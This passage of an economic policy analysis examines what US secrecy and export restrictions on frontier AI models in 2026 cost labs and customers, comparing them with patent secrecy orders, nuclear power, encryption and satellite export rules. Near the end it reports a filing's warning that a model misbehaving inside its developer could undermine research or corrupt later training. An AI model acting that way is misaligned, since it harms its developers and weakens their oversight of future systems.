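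The project could instead have its own commercial arm. In later work on an international AGI project, Forethought discusses an "Intelsat model" of AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Intelsat began in 1964 as an international consortium that ran communications satellites and sold their capacity. An American AI project organised similarly could fund research through sales, and customers might get newer models than under the other two arrangements.

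With no competitor, though, the project could charge high prices, and officials would have to divide its chips between customers and the military. They faced a small version of this problem with Mythos in April 2026. A bank unhappy with Anthropic's service at the time could move some of its work to OpenAI, but with only a state-run frontier project, it would have to wait or use an older model.

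## What earlier secrecy rules did to commercial technologies

The American restrictions on AI models in 2026 lasted weeks, which is too short to show what long-term secrecy does to an industry. Governments have restricted other commercial technologies for years, and economists have measured some of the effects. The most careful measurements come from patents, because the government sealed thousands of applications and later opened them.

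### Patents sealed in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during World War II, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. The orders covered radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography as well as weapons, and inventors could not appeal them. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

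Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would be misleading. Once public, the secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross therefore compared firms that had received many secrecy orders with firms that had received few, and patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly.

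Among firms with at least one secrecy order, those with a larger share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy were more likely to leave the field. Each additional ten percentage points in that share was associated with a drop of about 2.7 percentage points in the chance that the firm filed any patent in the field in the five years after the war, and a similar gap lasted until 1960. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop in those five years was 6.7 points. Gross found no clear effect on firms that also did war research under government contract.

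He used application dates to measure the effect of secrecy on later inventions. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 would be released within months. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents from 1940, after allowing for the normal difference between those years. About 13,000 other patents that officials examined but left open show no such pattern, so secrecy probably caused the difference. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later. The gap then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed research more than it prevented it.

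The evidence on commercial use comes from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. Gross searched five of its product catalogues, printed between 1938 and 1956, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This is consistent with a temporary ban on sales, though Du Pont may also have been too busy with military orders to offer some of these products to the public.

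Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because a firm that stops filing them may carry on its research as a trade secret. Gross thinks some research did stop, because small firms changed their behaviour most, even though large firms should find it easier to switch to trade secrets. American patents also did not list the earlier patents they built on until 1947, which leaves a gap in the records. Gross could not tell whether the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

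The orders did keep inventions secret. New technical words from the sealed patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders ended. Any estimate of the harm the orders did has to be weighed against that success.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Because war disrupted so much else, a peacetime study is a useful check. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines secrecy orders issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Inventors cannot cite a patent they cannot see, so the study looks at citations to older, public patents that a secret invention had built on. If secrecy holds up a whole line of research, later inventors should cite those older patents less.

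The study compared two groups of older patents. Inventions kept under secrecy orders for at least three years had built on the 505 patents in the first group, and open inventions had built on the 1,244 in the second. The study matched the groups by technical field, year and number of citations received up to the date of the order.

While the order lasted, patents in the secret group received 1.35 fewer citations on average. The reported 41% fall is relative to the average for both groups together, 3.31. Relative to the comparison group's average of 3.72, the fall is nearer 36%, and a different statistical model gave 29%. Five years after the secret patents were made public, the gap had widened to about 2.5 citations. In Gross's study the gap faded, so the two studies' findings differ on how well research recovers.

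Two checks make it more likely that secrecy was the cause. Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect, which makes sense because the Patent Office then kept every application confidential until it granted the patent, typically after about two years. The effect was also clear only where the later inventor worked more than 500 kilometres away, presumably because engineers nearby could learn about the technology in other ways.

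The matching cannot rule out the possibility that officials sealed inventions in fields where the follow-up work was itself about to become secret, in which case citations would fall even if research continued. However, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar drop among firms with no defence research contracts. Their sample contains only orders that officials eventually lifted, and they did not measure sales, so the study provides no direct evidence about commercial use.

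### Nuclear power

Gross left out the Manhattan Project patents because officials kept them sealed when they released the rest. The secrecy rules for nuclear technology were much stricter than a patent secrecy order. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissionable material and the plants that made it. General Electric and Westinghouse could work for the new Atomic Energy Commission as contractors, but no company could own a power reactor. An electricity company that wanted to try nuclear power could not buy a reactor or fuel, and could read little of the research.

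Congress ended the monopoly in 1954 and let private firms own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Companies were slow to invest. The first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the government paid for most of its reactor. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident, so Congress capped the industry's liability that year. The first full-scale station built with private money, Dresden, opened near Chicago in 1960, but companies did not order reactors in large numbers until the mid-1960s.

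The monopoly therefore lasted eight years, but companies probably would not have sold many reactors in that time, because the technology was unproven, coal was cheap, and the armed forces had priority for uranium. State control did not prevent civilian nuclear power in the Soviet Union, which connected a small reactor to its grid in 1954, or in Britain, which opened a much larger state-owned station in 1956.

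The government also paid for much of what companies later sold. The Shippingport reactor used a design from the navy's submarine programme, and reactors of that general type later dominated the American market. Private firms might have chosen a different design if they had been free to experiment in the 1940s, but nobody can know whether it would have been better.

### Encryption

Cryptography had the second-highest rate of wartime secrecy orders in Gross's data, after nuclear reactions. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, and the NSA worried that foreign governments would use them. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months, after protests.

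The NSA turned to persuasion. In 1981 a panel organised by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, though they could ignore its objections. This arrangement probably did industry very little harm, since most papers came out anyway and few of them described a product ready to sell.

It also depended on everyone cooperating. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The company agreed, but copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and an activist who obtained one posted it online.

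In the 1990s, American firms could generally export mass-market software only with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, and in 1995 a French student using many computers found one in eight days. The 128-bit keys in the domestic versions had 2^88 times as many possible values. Companies that exported software had to maintain two versions or sell the weaker one to their American customers too.

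Estimates of the cost differ widely. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, put it at a few hundred million dollars a year at least. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the economy would lose between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Most of the larger figure is a forecast of how much faster online business might have grown with better security, rather than lost software sales.

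Foreign firms filled part of the gap. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review. By then the lawsuits over encryption software had also put the old rules in doubt.

American software firms did very well overall during these years. Encryption was usually one feature of a larger product, and a customer in Germany was unlikely to give up Microsoft Windows over the length of its encryption keys. The restrictions probably hurt specialist security companies most, because they applied to those companies' whole product.

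### Commercial satellites

Satellites have the best sales figures of these cases, but what caused the changes in sales is the hardest to establish. Satellites were already a commercial business when the rules changed. A 2008 CSIS report noted that by 1999, commercial satellites and services brought in roughly twice as much revenue as the government and military market.

In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from State Department control to the Commerce Department's looser rules. A congressional committee then found that engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped China without a licence to investigate a failed rocket launch. Rockets and missiles share much of their technology. In March 1999 Congress had satellites and their parts put back on the munitions list, so the State Department regulated them as weapons under the International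 Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

The US share of the world satellite market then fell. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) puts the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue at 63% in 1996–98, 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–06. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) quotes CSIS figures showing a fall from 83% to 50% for commercial satellites. The French manufacturer Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" spacecraft in the early 2000s, and its market share grew from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

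### How much of the fall did the rule cause?

A slump in telecommunications began at about the same time, and satellite operators ordered less. That explains why American manufacturers earned less, but it explains their smaller market share less well, because the slump hurt their competitors too. Satellite Today adds that there were too many manufacturers worldwide for the work available.

The end of a building boom explains more of the decline. In the late 1990s, American firms built most of the satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two phone networks that needed large fleets in low orbits. These orders raised the American share just before the rule changed, so the share was bound to drop when they ended. For large communications satellites in high, fixed orbits, the US share of launches fell only from 72% to 62%. That ten-point fall is a better starting point for judging the rule than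 the 21-point fall in revenue share.

Even the ten-point drop cannot all be due to ITAR. European governments invested directly in their satellite companies and often preferred to buy from them. A satellite also takes several years to get from order to launch, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 had been ordered under the old rules, yet the American share was already falling by then.

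Lost sales are more direct evidence of the rule's effect. For the 2007 assessment, the Commerce Department surveyed 202 companies and business units, which reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years because of ITAR licensing. This was about 1% of the industry's revenue but about 17% of the companies' actual exports. The figure excludes sales lost to customers who never asked for a quote.

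Officials refused only about 1% of licence applications, so most of the harm came from delays. A company needed approval even to begin technical discussions with a foreign customer, and the average wait for that approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. Compliance cost the main manufacturers about 1% of their foreign sales, and the smallest suppliers between 6% and 8%.

In a larger Commerce Department survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 995 organisations that used the export system estimated their lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion over four years. Some said foreign customers had asked them to leave ITAR parts out of their bids or had redesigned products to avoid American components. One respondent wrote, "We are the supplier of last choice." The export system also led 28% of the universities that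 used it to change their research spending, compared with 9% of companies.

Companies answering such a survey stand to gain from looser rules, and they cannot know for certain why a customer went elsewhere. Other estimates have the same problems, and some are much higher. A study described in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* attributed most of a $1.2 billion loss in California in a single year to export controls. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, claimed a loss of $21 billion over a decade, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

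| Source of the estimate | Who lost sales | Period | Estimated loss | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | California satellite makers | 2000 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 202 space companies and units | 2003–06 | $2.35 billion | $0.59 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 995 users of the export system | 2009–12 | $1–2 billion | $0.25–0.5 billion |
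| Space Daily, citing the trade group | US satellite manufacturers | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | About $2 billion |

The two government surveys are the most trustworthy of these because they drew on many firms' reports of their own sales. They suggest a moderate loss. The American space industry was otherwise healthy, and its workforce grew by 22% between 2003 and 2006.

The market-share figures had more political influence. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* identifies the fall from 63% to 41%, measured over a slightly shorter period, as one of the two main pieces of evidence linking ITAR to foreign competition. By 2010 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, was complaining that the controls drove customers and some of the best engineers overseas.

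Loosening the rules took 15 years. Several bills failed in Congress between 2000 and 2004, and the government did not publish new rules for most commercial satellites until May 2014, according to SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014). By then European firms had spent years designing products without American parts, and customers have little reason to switch back once they have approved a new supplier.

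### How well the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI has something in common with each of these technologies, but it does not closely match any of them.

| Technology | How fast products changed | Who paid for development | How easily rivals could copy it | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Over decades | Mostly the state | Hard, since it needed nuclear material and heavy industry | None selling reactors in 1946 |
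| Encryption | Within a year or two | Companies and universities | Easy once somebody published the method | Hundreds of products by 1999 |
| Satellites | Over several years | Companies, with large government orders | Hard, since it needed specialised factories | A few, mainly European |
| Frontier AI | Within months | Investors and customers | Easy for stolen weights, hard for training from scratch | A few, mainly Chinese |

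AI changes much faster than satellites did. A 106-day wait was a nuisance to a company that needed several years to build its product. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so a wait that long could have outlasted a model's time as the company's newest public product. Fast change may also limit the damage, because a customer who leaves during a restriction can come back for the next model. A satellite maker that has redesigned its product to avoid an American part probably won't use that part again for years.

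The patent studies are also hard to apply to short delays, such as a 19-day ban on Fable 5. The 41% figure comes from orders that lasted at least three years, and orders of under a year had no measurable effect. The studies are more relevant to the cryptography methods that Anthropic and OpenAI are now withholding, if the secrecy lasts. Three years would cover several generations of AI models, so secrecy could prevent more follow-on research than it did with patents, or somebody could rediscover the methods long before the three years were up.

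Unlike nuclear research in the 1940s, frontier labs depend on private money. Gross found that firms with government research contracts fared much better under secrecy than firms without them. The labs earn most of their revenue from private customers, so they look more like the firms without contracts. But he also found that small firms suffered most, and Anthropic and OpenAI are very large, so his results give more cause for concern about a start-up with one restricted model than about either of them. Satellite makers were also partly protected because foreign sales were only 6% to 10.5% of the American space industry's revenue and the US government was a huge customer.

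Encryption is the closest precedent for how easily AI could be copied, but only for part of an AI system. Once Merkle's paper was online, any competent programmer could use it. A paper on a better training method would spread just as quickly, but a reader would still need thousands of chips to build a frontier model with it. Secrecy might therefore protect a lead in AI for longer than it did in encryption. It would work least well between neighbouring labs, and several leading labs are in or near San Francisco. The peacetime patent study found that secrecy had little effect at short distances, where people change jobs and talk to each other.

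The main lesson of the satellite case is that export rules can push allies to other suppliers. The State Department's process treated a sale to France much like a sale to China, and many of the customers who left were in friendly countries. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic similarly covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Satellite buyers who wanted to avoid American rules had to wait for Alcatel to design a new spacecraft, but AI customers can download an open-weight model the same day if one is good enough for the job.

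## What restrictions do to AI companies' revenue and investment

Delaying a model's release costs a frontier lab more than a delay costs most firms. The lab can charge extra for its best model only until a competitor offers one as good, and it must keep paying for computing power whether or not the model is on sale.

### How quickly a new capability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Their figures, published by Epoch AI, show that cost falling about 13-fold a year.

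In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Luna was one of three models that OpenAI initially limited to about 20 customers in June 2026, so the restriction held back a very cheap model as well as the most capable one.

If the cost falls 13-fold in 365 days, the fall over a delay of d days is:

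1 − 13^(−d/365)

For a 30-day delay, 13^(−30/365) is 0.81, so the cost falls by about 19%. Over 90 days it falls by about 47%.

The rate varies a good deal. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest, by about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a new level of performance. This stage matters most for a frontier lab. One explanation they suggest is that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also uses Epoch AI's benchmark data, estimates a slower fall of roughly five- to ten-fold a year. It cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

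The table gives the fall in cost at three of these rates. The first two delays are the lengths of the actual restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

| Delay | At 5-fold a year | At 13-fold a year | At 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| 19 days (Fable 5) | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 30 days | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| 90 days | 33% | 47% | 66% |

### Why the fall in cost is not the lost revenue

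The least a buyer has to pay for the same AI performance falls by 19% in 30 days, but a lab that waits that long does not lose 19% of its revenue. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI did not measure average prices. The lab's own cost of running the model also falls, and customers tend to use more AI as it gets cheaper and better. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, although the cost of any fixed level of performance had fallen by roughly the same factor.

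A lab's loss from a delayed release depends on how long it would otherwise have had the best product. Suppose a competitor will match its new model in 180 days. A 30-day delay takes away a sixth of the time in which the lab can charge a premium. If the competitor is only 60 days behind, the same delay takes away half.

If officials also hold the competitor back for 30 days, the lab still gets its full 180 days, and its only loss is having to wait a month for the money. That is true only if nobody outside the review catches up first. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of ability. In June the government held back both Anthropic and OpenAI, which limited what either could gain from the other's delay, but it did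 not hold back Chinese developers.

### What the June suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Tech Trends Digest (2026). That is about $129 million a day. Most of it continued because the older Claude models stayed on sale, including Opus 4.8, the best substitute for Fable 5. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) lists the price of the new models as $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus.

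A rough estimate is possible from these figures. Suppose Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue during the 19 days, and all its customers did the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price:

19 × $129 million × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ $245 million

The one-fifth figure is a guess. The loss would be larger if many customers left for another company. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic was short of computing power, as officials suspected that spring, because it could have used the freed-up chips to serve other customers.

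Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, so a loss of $245 million would be about 2% of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that total for the first half of the year, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, which contained nearly all of the suspension.

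The same accounts show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, one of the largest any company has recorded, but restrictions had almost nothing to do with it. An accounting charge made up $72.4 billion of the loss, because notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value along with the company.

Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, after Fable 5 returned. Mowshowitz blames unpopular versions of Opus, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept Fable users' data, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal lull. Some customers may also have been wary after June, but we can't separate that effect from the others using the revenue figures.

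OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. This comparison probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic has counted some sales through cloud partners in full while its peers counted only their own share, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 to everyone throughout its own 13-day restriction, so its immediate loss was probably small too.

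### Customers who left or hesitated

There seems to be no public figure for refunds or cancelled contracts after the June order. One customer, Legion LegalTech, regarded the loss of Fable 5 as a breach of contract, according to Weiss Ratings. Anthropic also faced a new lawsuit on 15 June, but the suit alleged that premium subscribers got less usage than the company had advertised.

There is better evidence of lost business from the Pentagon's decision in March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* quotes a claim that businesses were putting "pencils down" on projects because of the label. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.2% of the company's annualised revenue in May. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026, almost entirely from other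 customers.

This difference makes sense because a bank that loses a model for three weeks can use an older one and then switch back, but if it drops a project over the label, that work may go to another supplier for years.

### What investors did

Anthropic had no listed shares in June, so traders could not react to the order directly. The nearest equivalent, a contract for betting on the company's value before its listing, fell 3.7% after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. Applied to the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last funding round, that is about $36 billion, nearly 150 times the $245 million estimate of lost sales. If the price was a reliable signal, traders were more worried about future orders than about 19 days of revenue. But only about $8.6 million was at stake in the contract, so a few people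 could have moved the price.

Share prices of partners and suppliers are even less informative. The order reached Anthropic after American markets had closed on Friday 12 June, the day of SpaceX's record share sale. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter.

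Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell on 22 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Both companies supply Anthropic with computing power, but Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributes the falls to worries about spending on AI rather than to the ban. SpaceX dropped more than 10% the same day. *Stock Market Update* reports that Alphabet closed about 5% lower and had also just lost John Jumper, a Nobel Prize-winning researcher. Jumper was leaving for Anthropic, so his departure helped the company under restriction.

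FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared its predictions before and after the order. Its forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. Its central estimate of the company's value 90 days after listing rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX had sold its shares at a high price. But its pessimistic estimate, which it gave Anthropic a 10% chance of falling below, dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimated chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. When the government lifted the order, the pessimistic estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they illustrate how a short ban could harm a company's prospects without changing the most likely outcome.

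Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, making it the largest initial public offering ever. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price was above the company's proposed range and valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower valuation despite the higher share price because the figure is based on fewer shares.

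The Pentagon dispute did not stop investors from funding Anthropic either. In March, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) warned that the dispute endangered more than $60 billion already invested in the company. By the end of May, investors had put in another $65 billion.

This is strong evidence that the 2026 restrictions did not cut Anthropic off from money, but they may still have lowered the price investors paid. Revenue was growing so fast that it could have hidden a sizeable discount, and nobody knows what investors would have paid without the order.

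### What the share-sale documents disclose

In its prospectus, Anthropic named the June restrictions and warned that the government could take similar action again, according to a Reuters account in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning of "material revenue losses" directly follows the company's account of the Pentagon dispute. For export restrictions like those in June, the main stated danger is harm to the company's reputation with customers, partners, staff and investors.

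Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. That protection could be expensive for the lab. If a hospital is entitled to a refund whenever the government withdraws a model, for example, the lab takes on a risk it cannot control and may not be able to insure against.

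The filing also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) highlights two further risks: future rules could shrink the market by limiting where Anthropic can offer its models, and competitors in less regulated countries could grow faster.

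These warnings show what the company's lawyers thought could happen, but are poor evidence of how likely it is. Companies that sell shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's list, which includes the possible end of humanity, runs to about 94 pages.

### Paying for computing power

A lab has to order computing power long before it knows what its next models will earn. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $3.3 billion during a 30-day delay. Most of that spending would still be useful, because the same chips can be used to run older models or for research.

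Anthropic could survive a much longer interruption than it had in June. The $131 billion it held before the listing would have covered more than three years of computing costs at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. If those costs kept growing fourfold a year, the money would have lasted about 15 months. A smaller lab with a few months' cash and one good model would be in trouble much sooner.

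Uncertainty about release dates should worry lenders more than shareholders. Shareholders who accept the risk of a ban may also make large gains if the next model does well, while lenders receive at most the agreed interest. Lenders therefore have reason to worry when bad outcomes become worse or more likely, even if the most likely outcome stays the same.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre that one lab will rent. The lender estimates a 2% chance of default each year and expects to recover half its money after a default, so it needs one percentage point of interest to cover its expected losses. If the possibility of sudden government orders raises the chance of default to 4%, the lender needs two points, which costs the borrower another $100 million a year. These percentages are illustrative.

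The market for AI debt stayed open in June. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, planned a $25 billion bond offering on 15 June, the first working day after the order, according to The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* (2026). But Nvidia is very profitable and sells to nearly everyone in the industry, so its lenders had little reason to worry about one customer losing two products. The interest rate on a loan that depended on a single lab's payments would be a much better test of whether the order affected lending.

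Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between computing capacity a lab has contracted for and capacity that is powered, permitted and running. When a data centre opens late, Anthropic has to limit customers' use, turn away new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere. When a model is delayed, the lab instead has spare capacity that it had meant to use for new customers. A release delay therefore costs a lab least when computing is scarce, and most when it has just taken delivery of chips for a product it can't yet sell.

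A fixed wait is also easier to finance than an unpredictable one. A lab that expects every major model to spend 30 days in review can plan its launches and payments around that, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise customers to plan for it too. Under the June order, by contrast, Anthropic lost a product that was already on sale, with no date for its return. Oninvest (2026) argues that investors cannot treat an administrative order issued without hearings like ordinary regulatory risk. This 19-day interruption may damage a lender's confidence more than a scheduled 30-day review would.

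Roytburg quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who warned of a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if a similar order could cost it billions of dollars. The spending figures don't show either lab cutting back its research. A chilling effect would be easier to see in smaller companies that never raised the money for a frontier model, but they don't report what they decided not to build.

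### What the labs get in return

Government contracts have so far offset little of the cost of the restrictions. Even $200 million a year from the Pentagon would equal less than two days of revenue at Anthropic's May rate. Contracts may matter more for staying on good terms with officials. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that stays out of the voluntary review may find it harder to win federal work or become a trusted partner. A lab can also lose government money quickly. According to Roytburg, the Defense Department announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models.

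Fear of AI hacking should bring in some business, because companies that have read about Mythos Preview have a good reason to pay for a model that can check their software. A lab can also charge a high price for a restricted model. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens while only selected organisations could use it, compared with $50 for the models that Anthropic launched in June, though the difference may only reflect higher running costs. Even at the higher price, a lab would need very heavy use by a few customers to match what it could earn from the general public, and Anthropic gave some of the early usage away.

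A lab that can't sell a model can still use it internally, which is probably the most valuable compensation. Anthropic says in its filing that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, Nolan reports. Mowshowitz notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is also rising rapidly.

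A delay creates only part of this benefit, because a lab would use its best model internally even if customers had it too. The delay also keeps competitors from using the model to speed up their own research or training cheaper models on its answers, and it frees the chips that would have served customers. If these advantages made the lab's research 10% faster, a 30-day delay would bring its next model forward by only about three days, and the lab would go a month without selling the current one.

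Restrictions on the research itself would take away even that, as the June order partly did by shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees.

### The gap between the lab and the public

Labs already have better models than the ones they sell, because they test each model before release. A national-security review makes the public wait longer, and faster research can then widen the gap between internal and public models even if the wait stays the same.

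Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 90 days and tests each one for 30 days before releasing it. Its customers are 30 days behind the lab, or a third of a generation. Adding a 30-day federal review puts them 60 days behind, or two-thirds of a generation. If the lab then uses its models to cut the time between generations to 60 days, the same 60-day delay puts customers a full generation behind.

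Competition limits the gap between a lab's best model and what it releases, because the lab needs sales to pay for its chips and faces pressure to answer a rival's release with its best model. The gap would grow most if officials held back all the leading labs for a long time. Restricting them equally would also do the least harm to each lab's position against the others, so it would protect the companies' revenue better than the public's access.

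The more of a lab's value lies in models it uses privately, the harder it is for investors to decide what its shares are worth. They can try a released model and compare it with the competition, but they have to rely on the company's word for how good an unreleased one is.

Outsiders also can't easily see what goes wrong when companies use models internally. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that a model misbehaving inside the company could undermine its research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. CNAS thinks internal use creates risks that governments will find difficult to manage, and recommends requiring companies to report the most serious ones to the government. Officials would then know more about what the labs were holding back, but customers and shareholders might still know nothing about it.

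## Who gains and who loses among firms, customers and countries

The restrictions in the summer of 2026 did little damage to the labs' revenue. The effect on their customers varied more, because officials restored access for some before others, and for Anthropic's foreign partners last.

### What a place on the list is worth

Suppose two companies sell software that looks for security flaws. Officials approve one of them to use Mythos 5, while the other must use a public model that refuses many hacking requests. The first company can find flaws sooner, build what it learns into its product and tell customers that it has the better tool. SecurityWeek names Dragos, Tenable, Netskope and Rubrik among the firms that announced they had joined Project Glasswing around the start of June, and such announcements are also good advertising for a security company.

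Early access to the model probably helps large companies most, because a company such as a large bank has the engineers to deal with the flaws it finds. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. A small software firm might find 300 flaws in a weekend and need months to fix them.

Independent security researchers can lose income. Many report flaws to companies that offer rewards, which normally go only to the first person to report each flaw. A researcher using a public model now competes against organisations with a much better one.

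The rules for access have changed several times. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says new members had to meet the company's security requirements. According to GovCon Wire, Commerce gave no criteria for its own list in June. By November organisations could apply, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes for vetted organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who chose | Who got in | Known criteria |
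|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations | Mostly makers and maintainers of critical software |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after working with officials | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic's security requirements |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | More than 100 US institutions | None published |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, apparently with officials' approval | About 20 customers | None published |
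| November | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Organisations that pass vetting | Verification by Anthropic |

An application process is an improvement for small firms because they can at least ask to join. It is unclear whether officials also have a say in which applicants are accepted.

The law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor warns that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. Companies seem willing to accept these terms. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

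That demand gives officials some power over the firms that want to join. Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, told PBS in *Trump signs executive order* that the discretion in the June order could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Officials could do the same to a customer. There is no public evidence that they have excluded one for political reasons, but a rejected company would find it hard to tell whether they had.

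### Does the review protect the big labs?

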